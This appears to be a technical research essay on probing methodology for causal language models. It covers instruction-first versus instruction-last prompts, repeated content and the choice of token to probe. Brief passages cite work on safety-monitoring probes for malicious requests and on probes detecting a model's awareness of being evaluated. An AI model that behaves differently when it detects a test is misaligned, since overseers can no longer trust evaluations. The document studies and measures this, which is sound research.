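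The other argument comes from an experiment on Llama 3 models. The experiment used three combinations of model and question set with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, and ranked the attention heads by direct effect, which is how much a head's own output raises the score of the correct letter, not counting its influence through later layers. The heads that together supplied 80% of the direct effect were nearly identical in the two orders, and the strongest heads ranked the same. The post infers that the models use a similar mechanism in both orders, and that correct-answer features are therefore unlikely to be the main mechanism when the question comes first, since they cannot work when it comes last.

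Accuracy outside the three chosen combinations varied a good deal by order. The post calls the gap fairly small, but some of its figures are not:

| Model and question set | Question first | Options first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, one set | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct, another set | 80.8% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 91.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.8% | 74.8% |

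In the last row, the order that rules out correct-answer features did better, so a gap between the two orders is not a reliable sign of those features. Order can also matter for other reasons. Ok and Lee found a gap of over 14 percentage points when they moved a background passage from before the question and options to after them.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the toy example, the same head attended to the correct item in all four rows, whether it used the flag or not. A ranking by direct effect identifies the heads that deliver the answer, but not how the model chose it. The post acknowledges that a correct-answer circuit could use the same heads or work through indirect effects, and that such features may help in some prompts.

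Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which is one of the models in the post, and Qwen3-8B. They put the question before the options and trained a linear probe on the line break after each option to detect whether the model would choose that option. They trained the probe on school science questions because the answers in a simpler colour task already appeared in the question, so a probe could have learned to detect the repeated word. The probe ranked the correct option first on every colour question, across the middle and late layers of both models.

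Another probe could read the winning option's position from the line break after the last option, before the model reached "Answer:". When the researchers shuffled the letters without moving the options, this early signal still gave the winner's position but not its letter. The letter became readable only near the end of the prompt, in late layers. These models seem to pick an option first and look up its letter afterwards. Both instruction orders require this lookup, so the heads that write the letter are probably largely the same.

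The planted-flag test does show that shared heads don't imply a shared mechanism, at least when Llama-70B selects an item from a list. Sen Sharma and colleagues report the test for answers that name the item, not for lettered options, so it is less certain how much multiple-choice answers depend on flags. Planting a flag on a wrong option, with the question first, would test this directly.

### Content states and tasks the model has learned to expect

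When the instruction comes last, the content states cannot reflect it, but they can reflect the kinds of instruction that usually follow. The state for "cherry" may already contain "fruit" because that information has often been useful later in a text. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways this can happen, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one token that does not help predict the next token but will help further on. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps predict the next token also happens to be useful later.

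To tell them apart, they trained "myopic" models, in which a prediction error at a later token could not adjust how the model computed earlier hidden states. Such a model can still use breadcrumbs but has no incentive to pre-cache. They began with an artificial task. At each position *n*, the model received a random number *x*(*n*) and a switch *z*(*n*), which was 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It had to output

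*y*(*n*) = *z*(*n*) · [ sin(10*x*(*n* − 1)) + … + sin(10*x*(*n* − 10)) ] + (1 − *z*(*n*)) · *x*(*n*).

The sine of a number is needed only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions, never at the number's own position. When *p* is 0.01, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. Ordinary models still computed the sine in advance and had an error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. A model can therefore learn to compute a value in advance even when that value is rarely needed.

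The results were much weaker on ordinary text. A normally trained GPT-2 model had a prediction loss of 3.28, compared with 3.40 for the myopic version. Without any information from earlier tokens, the loss was 5.33, so breadcrumbs supplied most of the benefit of context. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature that is useful at some positions at others where it has no use. They found that a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented even squares that had no bearing on the next move, though less accurately than squares that did. Pre-caching and shared weights both contributed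 to this. In small models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely affected how well probes could read grammatical features. Finding a feature in the content is therefore weak evidence that the model computed it in preparation for a question.

Being able to read upcoming words from a hidden state is also weak evidence. Rofin and colleagues found that, in Gemma 2, features that mainly influenced later predictions contributed less to this ability than those that mainly influenced the next prediction. How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), information about upcoming words declined steadily with distance in models trained on sequences from an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models trained to find paths.

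Models also do a lot of their work only after they know the question. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of seven boxes, then operations that added, removed or moved objects, and finally a query such as "Box 1 contains the". Probes at CodeLlama-13B's last token identified where objects mentioned in the prompt were with accuracy below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). They might have done better if the model had kept a running record of every box. Probes for whether an object was in the queried box reached nearly 0.9 (chance was about 0.5).

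Probing the final full stop before the query gave no better results, which suggests that the last token had not simply dropped information about the other boxes once the query named one. The researchers also could not decode a box's updated contents from the words describing each operation. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, likewise found that models can do mental arithmetic with almost all the input-specific calculation at the last token, after a few middle layers have moved the numbers there.

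Training on a particular judgement may also have little effect on the content states. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, added 2,000 labelled examples of human and AI-written news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers about authorship changed considerably, but probes on the texts changed little.

A relevance contrast should therefore distinguish probing for a feature from probing for a match. In the toy example, the entries for "fruit" and "vehicle" are the same under both instructions even when the model uses flags, and only the third entry changes. A probe for "is a fruit" would show no effect of relevance, but a probe for "matches the instruction" would show a large one. The first probe is more likely to show an effect when the model does not fully compute the feature by default. Nationality may be such a feature, since the causality score rose from 0.504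 to 0.625 when Sen Sharma and colleagues put "Recall the nationality of these people:" before an instruction-last list.

Testing whether training on a common task has shaped the content states requires comparing models on the same text, for example the same model before and after training on that task. Comparing two instructions that come after the content cannot test this.

### Matching the order to the hypothesis

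The order should follow from where the hypothesis places the effect:

| Hypothesis | Order | Where to measure | What a null result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance changes how the model encodes the content | Instruction-first | Content tokens | The probe found no change in encoding. The model may still select on demand. |
| Relevance changes how the model uses the content afterwards | Instruction-last | Tokens after the content | The measurement found no change in use. A null result on the content tokens means nothing, because causal attention guarantees it. |
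| The model computes a feature before it knows whether it will need it | Instruction-last, or no instruction | Content tokens, without comparing instructions | The probe could not read the feature. The model may compute it later. |
| The order changes the mechanism | Both | The same intervention in each order | The intervention found no difference. Other parts of the mechanism may still differ. |

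A null result is stronger evidence if the model performs the task well under both instructions and the same method can detect an effect known to exist. Moving a flag as described above would provide such an effect for an instruction-first contrast, and patching the query would provide one for an instruction-last contrast. If the planted flag changes the answer but the probe finds no difference between conditions, the probe is probably missing something.

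Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a review's sentiment only when the task requires it. The researcher compares two instructions, "Is this review positive?" and "How many sentences does this review have?", and uses a probe to predict sentiment from the review's tokens. If the instruction comes last and the probe is 90% accurate in both conditions, this suggests that the model computes sentiment without being asked. It can't show whether relevance matters, because the two accuracies had to be equal.

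An instruction that comes first can change how the model encodes the review. If probe accuracy is 90% under both instructions, that is therefore evidence that relevance has little effect on how readable sentiment is. If the accuracies are 90% and 75%, the instruction has changed the encoding, but the researcher still has to show that this was due to relevance rather than some other difference between the two instructions.

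## Repeating the content after the instruction

In an instruction-first prompt, the content's hidden states can reflect the task, but the model never processes the content without the instruction already in context. A third layout puts one copy of the content before the instruction and another after it, so a single run covers both cases.

### One prompt with two copies

For the fruit task, the prompt would read "Here is a list: cherry, knife, pants, ambulance. Find the fruit. Here is the list again: cherry, knife, pants, ambulance. Answer:". In the other condition, "vehicle" replaces "fruit". The first copy has the same hidden states in both conditions, as in any instruction-last prompt. Each token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, the instruction, and earlier tokens in the second copy.

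The toy model from earlier, in which each token becomes the average of itself and all earlier tokens, gives an idea of what to expect. The content, with values 1 and 3, appears both before and after the instruction, which has a value of 5, −5 or 0.

| Instruction value | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2 | 2.5, 2.6 |
| −5 | 1, 2 | 0, 0.6 |
| 0 | 1, 2 | 1.25, 1.6 |

Changing the instruction from 5 to −5 alters only the second copy. But the two copies also differ when the value is 0, which stands for a neutral sentence, so a difference between them within one prompt is not evidence that the instruction changed anything.

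Subtracting the first copy as a baseline doesn't help either. If *f* is a token's state in the first copy, and *s*(A) and *s*(B) are its states in the second copy under instructions A and B, then

(*s*(A) − *f*) − (*s*(B) − *f*) = *s*(A) − *s*(B).

The first-copy baseline cancels when the two conditions are compared because it is the same in both. The first copy is still useful for checking that the conditions match before the instruction, and a probe on it measures what the model had encoded before the instruction appeared. A third condition with a neutral sentence is a better baseline for finding out whether one instruction strengthens a feature or the other weakens it, because its second copy is also a repetition.

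The main advantage over an instruction-first prompt is that every token in the second copy comes after the whole content. Suppose the instruction is "find the heaviest item". In the first copy, the state for "pants" can't depend on the items that come later. The whole list precedes the second copy, so the state for "pants" there could already mark it as a wrong answer.

### Evidence that the second copy takes in later information

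The best evidence comes from work on text embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts so that similar texts have similar vectors. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Rewrite the sentence: *x*, rewritten sentence: *x*" and averaged the hidden states of only the second *x*. They call the result an echo embedding.

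One experiment tested whether early tokens in the second copy reflect later ones. It compared an original sentence with two others that had the same opening. One ended with a paraphrase of the original's ending, and the other ended with something different in meaning. In a single copy, the openings have identical states because a causal model can't attend to later tokens. In the second copy, the opening's states were typically more similar to the original's when the endings agreed in meaning. The model was Mistral-7B without further training, so ordinary causal models can use the first copy in this way.

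On a standard embedding benchmark, echo embeddings scored over 9% higher than single-copy embeddings without fine-tuning, but only about 0.7% higher with it. Early tokens can also be given information about later ones without repeating the text. *Causal2Vec* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small bidirectional model to summarise the text in one extra token, which is placed before the text. This method scored slightly higher than fine-tuned echo embeddings, 66.10 against 64.68.

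The gain also appears for individual tokens. In "Paris released a new album", a causal model processes "Paris" before the words that show it is a musician's name. In *Just Pass Twice*, Ewais, Hashish and Ali (2026) trained a classifier to label names using the second copy's states. It scored 70.9 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 55.7 for a version trained on a single copy. A version without category definitions in the prompt scored 65.2, although its classifier still used the definitions. This suggests that task information in the prompt can make token states more useful for the task, although the researchers fine-tuned each version.

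Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues (2026), in *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling*, compared repetition with removing the causal restriction on attention. After fine-tuning, repetition with two to eight extra copies had the higher average score in all seven models they tested, by 0.1 to 3.1 points.

Interpretability researchers have begun to use the method too. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) appended each paragraph to itself and analysed only the second half, so that every token would have information about the others. These studies show that repeating the content can give its tokens information from later in the text. None of them compared second copies under a relevant and an irrelevant instruction, so they don't show whether relevance affects how the model processes the second copy.

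### Copying, position and unusual input

A token in the second copy can take information from the first copy instead of working it out again. Induction heads do part of this. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to whatever followed it, and predict the same continuation. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can predict the entire second half of a repeated random sequence by copying. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues found other heads that copy whole words by meaning and also support tasks such as translation. Ewais and colleagues found that tokens in the second copy attended both to their counterparts in the first and to related words.

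If a probe finds "is a fruit" in the second copy when the task is to find vehicles, the model may have copied that feature from the first copy, so the result would not show that the model computes the feature again when it is irrelevant. Such copying may also hide an effect of relevance, because the first copy is the same whether or not the feature is relevant.

Attention blocking can test for this. The experimenter prevents the second copy from attending to the first and checks whether the difference between instructions remains. The instruction's tokens also attend to the first copy and could pass on its information, so the experimenter should block that attention too.

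The second copy is also at a later position, closer to the answer. The effect of repeated text can depend greatly on position. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, found in 13 models that repeating a word many times could make it less likely to appear in the next sentence. In the three models tested for immediate continuation, the repetition made the word more likely.

Exact repetition is also unusual and may put the model in an unusual state. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured how far attention heads departed from their average behaviour. On natural text, induction heads ranked in the bottom third of the network's heads on this measure. On repeated text, four of them had the largest increases in departure of any head. A finding about the second copy may therefore not apply to content that appears once.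 Introducing the second copy with a phrase such as "Here is the list again" would at least explain the repetition.

Copying, position and unfamiliarity don't invalidate a comparison between the second copy under instruction A and the second copy under instruction B. Both second copies repeat and follow the same first copy, and they start at the same position if the instructions have the same number of tokens. These factors can still change the size of the difference, but there would be no difference if the instruction were the same. As in an instruction-first prompt, the instruction might affect the second copy for reasons other than relevance.

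### Moving a passage in multiple-choice questions

None of this shows whether a model answers better when it can reread the content. Ok and Lee provide the most detailed evidence on what happens when a model processes part of a prompt without information that comes later. They tested 21 causal models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of four-option reading questions. They placed the passage either before or after the question and options. Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last, a gap of 14.72 points.

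They considered three explanations. If the models were unused to seeing the passage last, examples in that format should have helped, but five examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. If the models had forgotten the options by the end of the passage, they should have been worse at repeating them, but they recalled 94.7% of the options with the passage last and 93.5% with it first. The remaining explanation was causal attention, which prevents the hidden states of the options from reflecting a passage that comes after them.

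The gap was small in models with less restricted attention. It was 2.30 points in encoder-decoder models, which process the whole prompt bidirectionally, and 0.02 points in encoder-only models. The second figure means little, because those models averaged only 21% to 24%, no better than guessing. Dream, a diffusion model that averaged about 78%, is better evidence. Its attention is bidirectional within blocks, and its two versions had gaps of −0.43 and 1.50 points. FalconMamba, which processes text strictly from left to right without using attention, had gaps of over 18 points.

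Ok and Lee also intervened on the 21 causal models:

| Prompt | Intervention | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | None | 69.26% | |
| Passage first | Block attention from the options to the passage | 42.46% | −26.8 |
| Passage last | None | 54.54% | |
| Passage last | Patch in option states from the passage-first prompt | 60.49% | +6.0 |
| Passage last | Repeat the options after the passage | 62.76% | +8.2 |

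The blocking result is less straightforward than it looks. If blocking only removed the options' access to the passage, accuracy should have fallen to about the passage-last level, not 12 points below it. Averaging the paper's per-model results by family reveals why it fell further:

| Family | Passage first | Passage first, attention blocked | Passage last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | 64.5% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
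| Gemma (4 models) | 70.3% | 58.8% | 55.9% |
| Qwen (11 models) | 71.5% | 31.4% | 55.7% |

Llama and Gemma fell to roughly the passage-last level, as the explanation predicts. Qwen fell almost to chance, so blocking probably disrupted something else in the Qwen models. (The paper's main text reports similar drops of 25 to 28 points for all three families, but its per-model results contradict this.) Blocking may cause similar disruption in other tests that use repeated-content prompts, so it is worth checking for.

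Patching raised accuracy by about 9 points on average in Qwen and 7 in Gemma, but lowered it by about 1 point in Llama. Repeating the options helped all 21 models on average. This result is the most relevant here because the model can use the passage when it processes the repeated options, without any change to its internals.

Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the gap to 7.47 points, which fits the explanation, since the models write their reasoning after the whole prompt and can draw on all of it. But accuracy was also lower in both orders, at 58.11% and 50.64%, and the scoring method differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from better use of the passage. The result for Gemini 3 Flash Preview is clearer, because reasoning cut its gap from 11.84 to 1.97 points while raising accuracy in both orders to over 90%.

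In these experiments, the options lacked information from the passage. The question came before the options in both orders, so the options could always reflect what the model had to look for. The study therefore contains no relevance contrast, and its 14.72 points don't measure how much relevance changes the encoding of content. It does show that early tokens lack information that comes later, that this can affect the answer, and that repeating the tokens restores some of the missing information.

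### Whether late information is inaccessible

Ok and Lee conclude that a passage placed last is "effectively inaccessible". On average, the 21 models did about as well with the passage last as without it. But causal attention does not prevent the answer position from reading the passage, and other results in the same paper show that models can use it there:

| Test | Passage first | Passage last | No passage |
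|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, multiple choice (accuracy) | 87.35% | 75.50% | 66.43% |
| Ten open models, free answers (F1) | 61.18 | 49.53 | 17.26 |
| FalconMamba, multiple choice (accuracy) | 72.19% | 53.96% | 56.75% |

Only FalconMamba's results fit the claim that the late passage is inaccessible. For Gemini, the late passage added 9 points. In the free-answer test, it added 32 points of F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. "Underused" would be a better description. Ok and Lee acknowledge in their appendix that the constraint applies to the options' hidden states, and that a good enough final step could in principle make up for it.

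The type of task may explain part of the difference. In the free-answer test, the answer is usually a phrase in the passage, so the model mainly has to find it. In the multiple-choice test, the model has to compare four options with the passage. When the passage comes last, much of that comparison has to happen near the end of the prompt.

The free-answer test also tests instruction order directly, because only the question and the passage change places. The models scored 11.66 points lower with the question first, even though that order allows the passage's hidden states to reflect the question. With the question last, they had to select what was relevant after processing the passage. The models that Sen Sharma and colleagues tested on lists were also highly accurate with the instruction last. The ability to encode relevance in the content is neither necessary nor sufficient for good answers.

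### Do models answer better after a second reading?

Several studies have tested whether repetition improves answers. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) repeated the question before the model began to reason and found consistent gains, except in some tests on ChatGPT. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question did not affect performance on three sets of reading and factual questions.

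Leviathan, Kalman and Matias repeated the entire prompt in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025). In early 2025, they ran 70 comparisons with seven models, without step-by-step reasoning. Repetition gave significantly better results in 47 and significantly worse results in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so length alone cannot explain the gains. With step-by-step reasoning, repetition had five wins, one loss and 22 ties, perhaps because the models often began by restating the request.

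On multiple-choice questions, repeating the prompt produced larger accuracy gains when the options originally came before the question. Repeating such a prompt gives options, question, options, question, so the model processes the second copy of the options with the question already in context. When the question comes first, this is already true of the first copy. The difference in gains fits the idea that having the question in context helps a model process the options, though prompts that start with lower accuracy also have more room to improve.

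More recent results are less uniform. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that full repetition raised Qwen2.5-3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 66.9 to 68.5, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 62.5 to 60.3. Repeating only the 15% of tokens that were hardest to predict gave an average of 68.3 and an MMLU score of 63.2, both higher than without repetition.

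In *Just read twice*, Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024) used the layout closest to the one described here: passage, question, passage, question. They designed it for recurrent models such as Mamba, whose limited memory can retain more of the relevant information when the question comes before the passage. Across 16 such models, it raised scores by an average of 11.0 points. Two transformers, which can attend to the whole passage at any time, also gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, so limited memory cannot be the only reason repetition helps.

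These gains do not show that relevance caused the improvement, because the second reading would also help if the model only needed to see the whole passage before encoding it. Two prompts could separate these explanations:

| Prompt | Second copy follows the whole content | Second copy follows the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Content, neutral sentence, content, instruction | Yes | No |
| Content, instruction, content, instruction | Yes | Yes |

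Both prompts contain two copies of the content and end with the instruction. If the neutral sentence is as long as the instruction, the copies also have the same positions. Higher accuracy with the second prompt would then suggest that the model processes the second copy better when the instruction comes before it. The second prompt also states the instruction twice, but *Asking Again and Again* suggests that this alone has little effect.

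Even then, the model might use the instruction to select from the first copy when it answers. To test whether it relies on the second copy, the experimenter can replace that copy's states with those from the other condition, for example swapping the "find the fruit" states for the "find the vehicle" states. If the answer moves towards "ambulance", the model uses information about the task that the second copy carries. If the answer stays the same, the first copy may have been enough to produce it, so the next step is to block the tokens after the second copy from attending to the first and repeat the patch.

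## Choosing which token to probe

After settling the order of the prompt, an experimenter still has to choose which hidden states to give the probe. Many studies use the last token of the prompt, which *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) describes as a common starting point for causal models. It is a sensible default because only the last token can draw on the whole prompt. Other researchers treat the position as a setting to tune. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, tries several tokens at the end of the chat template.

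Tuning the probe position is reasonable when the goal is prediction. In a test of task relevance, tuning tends to favour positions where the answer is easy to read, and these may reveal little about how the model encoded the content. It is better to choose the position based on the hypothesis, before looking at the results.

The table lists the main candidate tokens and what a difference between two instructions could mean at each. A prefix effect is any change in the content's hidden states caused by a change in the preceding words, whether or not it concerns relevance.

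| Probed token | Instruction-first | Instruction-last |
|---|---|---|
| Last content token | Can reflect relevance, with the whole content in context. Other prefix effects look the same. | No difference is possible. |
| Mean over the content | As above, but averaging dilutes a change that affects only a few tokens. | No difference is possible. |
| Punctuation just after the content | Can reflect relevance, at a token that is the same for every text. | No difference is possible if it comes before the instruction. |
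| Instruction tokens | Cannot reflect the content. Any difference comes from the wording. | Can show what the model takes from the content for the task, mixed with the wording. |
| Answer position | Mixes content, instruction and answer. | Has the same mixture, but the content's own states cannot be the source of a difference. |
| Mean over the whole prompt | Mixes the content with everything around it. | Can differ only because of tokens after the content. |
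| Generated tokens | Can show how the model uses the content, but the words may differ between conditions. | Same as instruction-first. |

### Tokens within the content

In an instruction-first prompt, the last content token is a natural place to test whether relevance changes the encoding. It comes after the instruction and the rest of the content, but before the tokens that introduce the answer.

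It can also hold more information than the end of the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) probed whether a choice was oriented towards the short or the long term. The first probe used the line break at the end of the chat template, which is the same in every prompt. Moving the probe to the last token of the choice raised accuracy from about 93% to 99.2%. Some of this gain could come from the final words, since a word like "tomorrow" already indicates a short-term choice.

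A probe that reads only one token can also miss the feature. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the assumption that the full stop in "Boston is in the US." carries everything the model has computed about whether the statement is true. In the fruit list, the last content token belongs to "ambulance", so it may carry little information about "cherry". A probe for "matches the instruction" should therefore read each item at its own last token.

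Averaging over the content avoids picking a token, but if relevance changes only one token in 90, the average moves by a ninetieth of that change. In an instruction-first prompt, the average also includes early tokens that the model processed before most of the content.

Averaging often does worse in practice. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained probes on a version of GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, false answers and positive sentiment. Averaging over the passage was substantially less accurate than using the last token. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), which tested Gemma-3-27B, averaging over the task's own tokens also did visibly worse than using any of three positions around the end of the user's turn, and those three gave nearly the same results as each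 other.

The last token is not always a good choice, though. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that distinguish tests from real use. At the last token, the probes worked in five models but were near chance in most layers of a sixth, Nemotron3-49B. The researchers therefore also reported an average over the prompt for that model.

Comparing positions fairly requires training a separate probe at each one. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out, hidden states at intermediate tokens have their own averages and spread. A probe trained at the last token may fail there even if the information is present.

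### Punctuation after the content

A full stop or line break directly after the content comes after all of it and is the same token for every text, so a probe there can't succeed just by recognising the last word. There is also some evidence that models collect information at such tokens.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that sentiment accumulates at commas and full stops, which have no sentiment of their own. They gave the model Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, then had it predict how one of them would feel about an invitation. Keeping the attention pattern fixed, they replaced the values that later tokens read from the phrase about the person's taste. They measured how far this reduced the model's preference for the right answer:

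| Values replaced | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Whole phrase, including the comma | −75% |
| Phrase without the comma | −38% |
| Comma only | −37% |

The comma mattered about as much as all the words before it. Reliance on punctuation also grew as more text followed it. In a version with full stops, the effect of replacing the full stop was 0.29 times that of replacing the phrase when no extra text followed, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens followed.

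In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained models to reconstruct the preceding text from the hidden states of a single token. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words such as "the", and worst from nouns. Removing punctuation from a long-text benchmark also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 38.8% to 35.9%, but this is weaker evidence because removing punctuation makes the text itself harder to follow.

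The pattern varies between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer logic questions and then set selected hidden states to zero. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result needs careful interpretation, because the question mark, which was enough on its own in the last five layers, is also the last token in the paper's example prompt, and the model produces its answer from that token.

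For an instruction-first contrast, the punctuation after the content is worth probing as well as the content itself, because the model may store a summary there. If it doesn't, a null result at the punctuation is not very informative.

### Tokens of the instruction

Activations at the instruction tokens can't carry information about the content unless the content comes first. In that order, the instruction tokens are the first tokens at which relevance can have an effect.

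Experiments on models that accept images show how this can work. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA models an image followed by a question. They blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, a few layers at a time, and measured the effect on the answer. In the lower layers, the question tokens took in general information about the whole image. In the middle layers, they took in information about the objects the question was about, and in the higher layers this information moved to the last position.

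In *What's in the Image?* (2024), researchers asked a model to describe an image. When they blocked the request tokens from attending to the image, the model failed completely. When they blocked only the generated tokens, the model still had an F1 score of 0.4, so the request tokens must have passed some information about the image to the generated tokens.

Instruction tokens are harder to compare because the instructions differ. The hidden states for "fruit" and "vehicle" would differ even if the model ignored the list. One solution is to train a probe within each condition to predict some feature of the content, then compare the accuracies. Every prompt in a condition has the same instruction, so its wording can't help the probe tell one text from another. It also helps to end both instructions with the same token, such as a full stop.

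### Averaging over the whole prompt

A whole-prompt average can make an instruction-last contrast look like evidence about the content when it contains none. Suppose the content has 90 tokens and is followed by an instruction of 10 tokens. Let *d* be the average difference between the two conditions at the instruction tokens. The difference at every content token is zero, so the whole-prompt average differs by

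(90 × 0 + 10 × *d*) / 100 = *d* / 10.

If *d* is 2 for one number in the hidden state, the average changes by 0.2. A linear probe can compensate for the small change by using a larger weight. Subtracting the two averages for each text cancels the content exactly and leaves only the instruction's contribution.

Instructions of different lengths also change how much the content counts in the average. With 90 content tokens, the content makes up 90% of the average if the instruction has 10 tokens, but about 82% if it has 20. The content's contribution therefore differs by about 8% of the content's own mean, even though none of its hidden states have changed.

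A study of safety monitoring contains a real example. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added various suffixes after a user's message and trained probes to detect malicious requests. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random malicious request above a random harmless one. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B at one layer:

| Suffix | AUC, mean over all tokens | Change in AUC at the last token |
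|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | |
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | 93.5% | −0.1 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | 93.8% | +3.8 |
| Classify the input as A or B | 94.0% | +3.6 |

With the average, the fact about the ocean produced most of the gain. The message's own hidden states were the same in every row, so only the added tokens changed the average. Someone who compared only the first and third rows might wrongly conclude that asking about malice had improved how the model encoded the message.

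At the last token, the probe results differed between the ocean fact and the classification instructions, but the meaningless labels A and B worked nearly as well as the real ones. Most of the gain in AUC therefore came from asking for a classification, whether or not the instruction named malice. The real labels did help at a strict threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless requests. They raised the share of malicious requests detected by 19.6 percentage points, while A and B lowered it by 8.4 points.

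The simplest precaution is to average the content tokens separately and never combine them with the instruction.

### Tokens the model generates

Generated tokens come after both the content and the instruction, whichever of the two comes first. They are often the best choice for detecting wrong answers. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that information about whether an answer was true was concentrated in the tokens that stated the answer. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) extended this approach to the key tokens of both question and answer, such as "South Carolina" and "capital" in the question and "Columbia" in the answer.

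In a relevance contrast, the model usually generates different words under the two instructions. If the probe finds "is a fruit" in the generated word "cherry", it may only be detecting the word itself. To avoid this, the experimenter can supply the same opening, such as "The item is", in both conditions and probe those tokens. The probed words are then identical, although their activations can still reflect the coming answer.

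Information about the content may also become harder to read as the response goes on. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of film reviews with 87.4% accuracy on the prompt and 75.4% at the 20th generated token. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also reports the best results just before the model began to reason, although the best probe's median AUC was only 0.661 and scores on one benchmark were higher later in the response.

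### What the answer position contains

The model's activations at the answer position combine the instruction, the answer it is preparing, and content carried forward from earlier tokens. In the fruit task, a probe there could use the instruction or the coming answer alone to distinguish the two conditions, even if the model encoded the list identically in both.

Blocking the answer position's attention to the instruction doesn't fully remove the instruction's influence. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested this in a model that answers questions about images. Blocking lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2% when the question came last and had no effect when it came first. Punctuation and other tokens between the question and the answer position had already picked up the question's content, and the answer position could still attend to them.

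There is also direct evidence that hidden states here reflect the coming answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, measured how concentrated a model's answers to a question were. If *m*(*a*) is the probability of answer *a*, their measure is

*C* = Σ *m*(*a*)²,

which is the chance that two independent attempts give the same answer. Two answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.82, while two equally likely answers give 0.5. From the last prompt token, a linear probe could tell which of two questions had the more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time, across four models and three datasets. If one instruction makes the model more certain than the other, a probe could pick up that certainty and mistake it for relevance.

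Yu and colleagues also probed the last token of each candidate answer. They always trained the probe to favour correct answers, but varied whether the model itself preferred the correct answer in the training pairs. The probe beat a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability when it was trained on pairs where the model preferred the correct answer, but did worse than the baseline when the model preferred the wrong one. The probe had apparently learned, at least in part, which answer the model favoured.

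*Cosine Misleads* (2026) found something similar when comparing variants of a vision-language model. Probe accuracy at the answer token had a correlation of 0.98 with benchmark performance, compared with 0.20 at another position in the same models.

Moving the probe slightly earlier only partly solves the problem. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models reasoned about a situation before giving a judgement. Because a probe just before the judgement might detect only the choice of answer, the researchers moved it to the last prompt token, before any reasoning. Average accuracy was 73.8% there, compared with 71.1% at the later position, so the information was available early. But the results from Yu and colleagues suggest that the last prompt token may already reflect the likely answer. Earlier tokens can also be more informative about the content. *Beyond Behavioural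 Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that the intensity of pain or pleasure described in a prompt was easier to read a few tokens before the end.

Researchers can choose a list for which two instructions have the same answer. For "orange, knife, pants, ambulance", the answer is "orange" whether the instruction is "find the fruit" or "find the colour". A difference between the two instructions at the answer position then can't come from the answer word, although it can still come from the instruction or the model's certainty.

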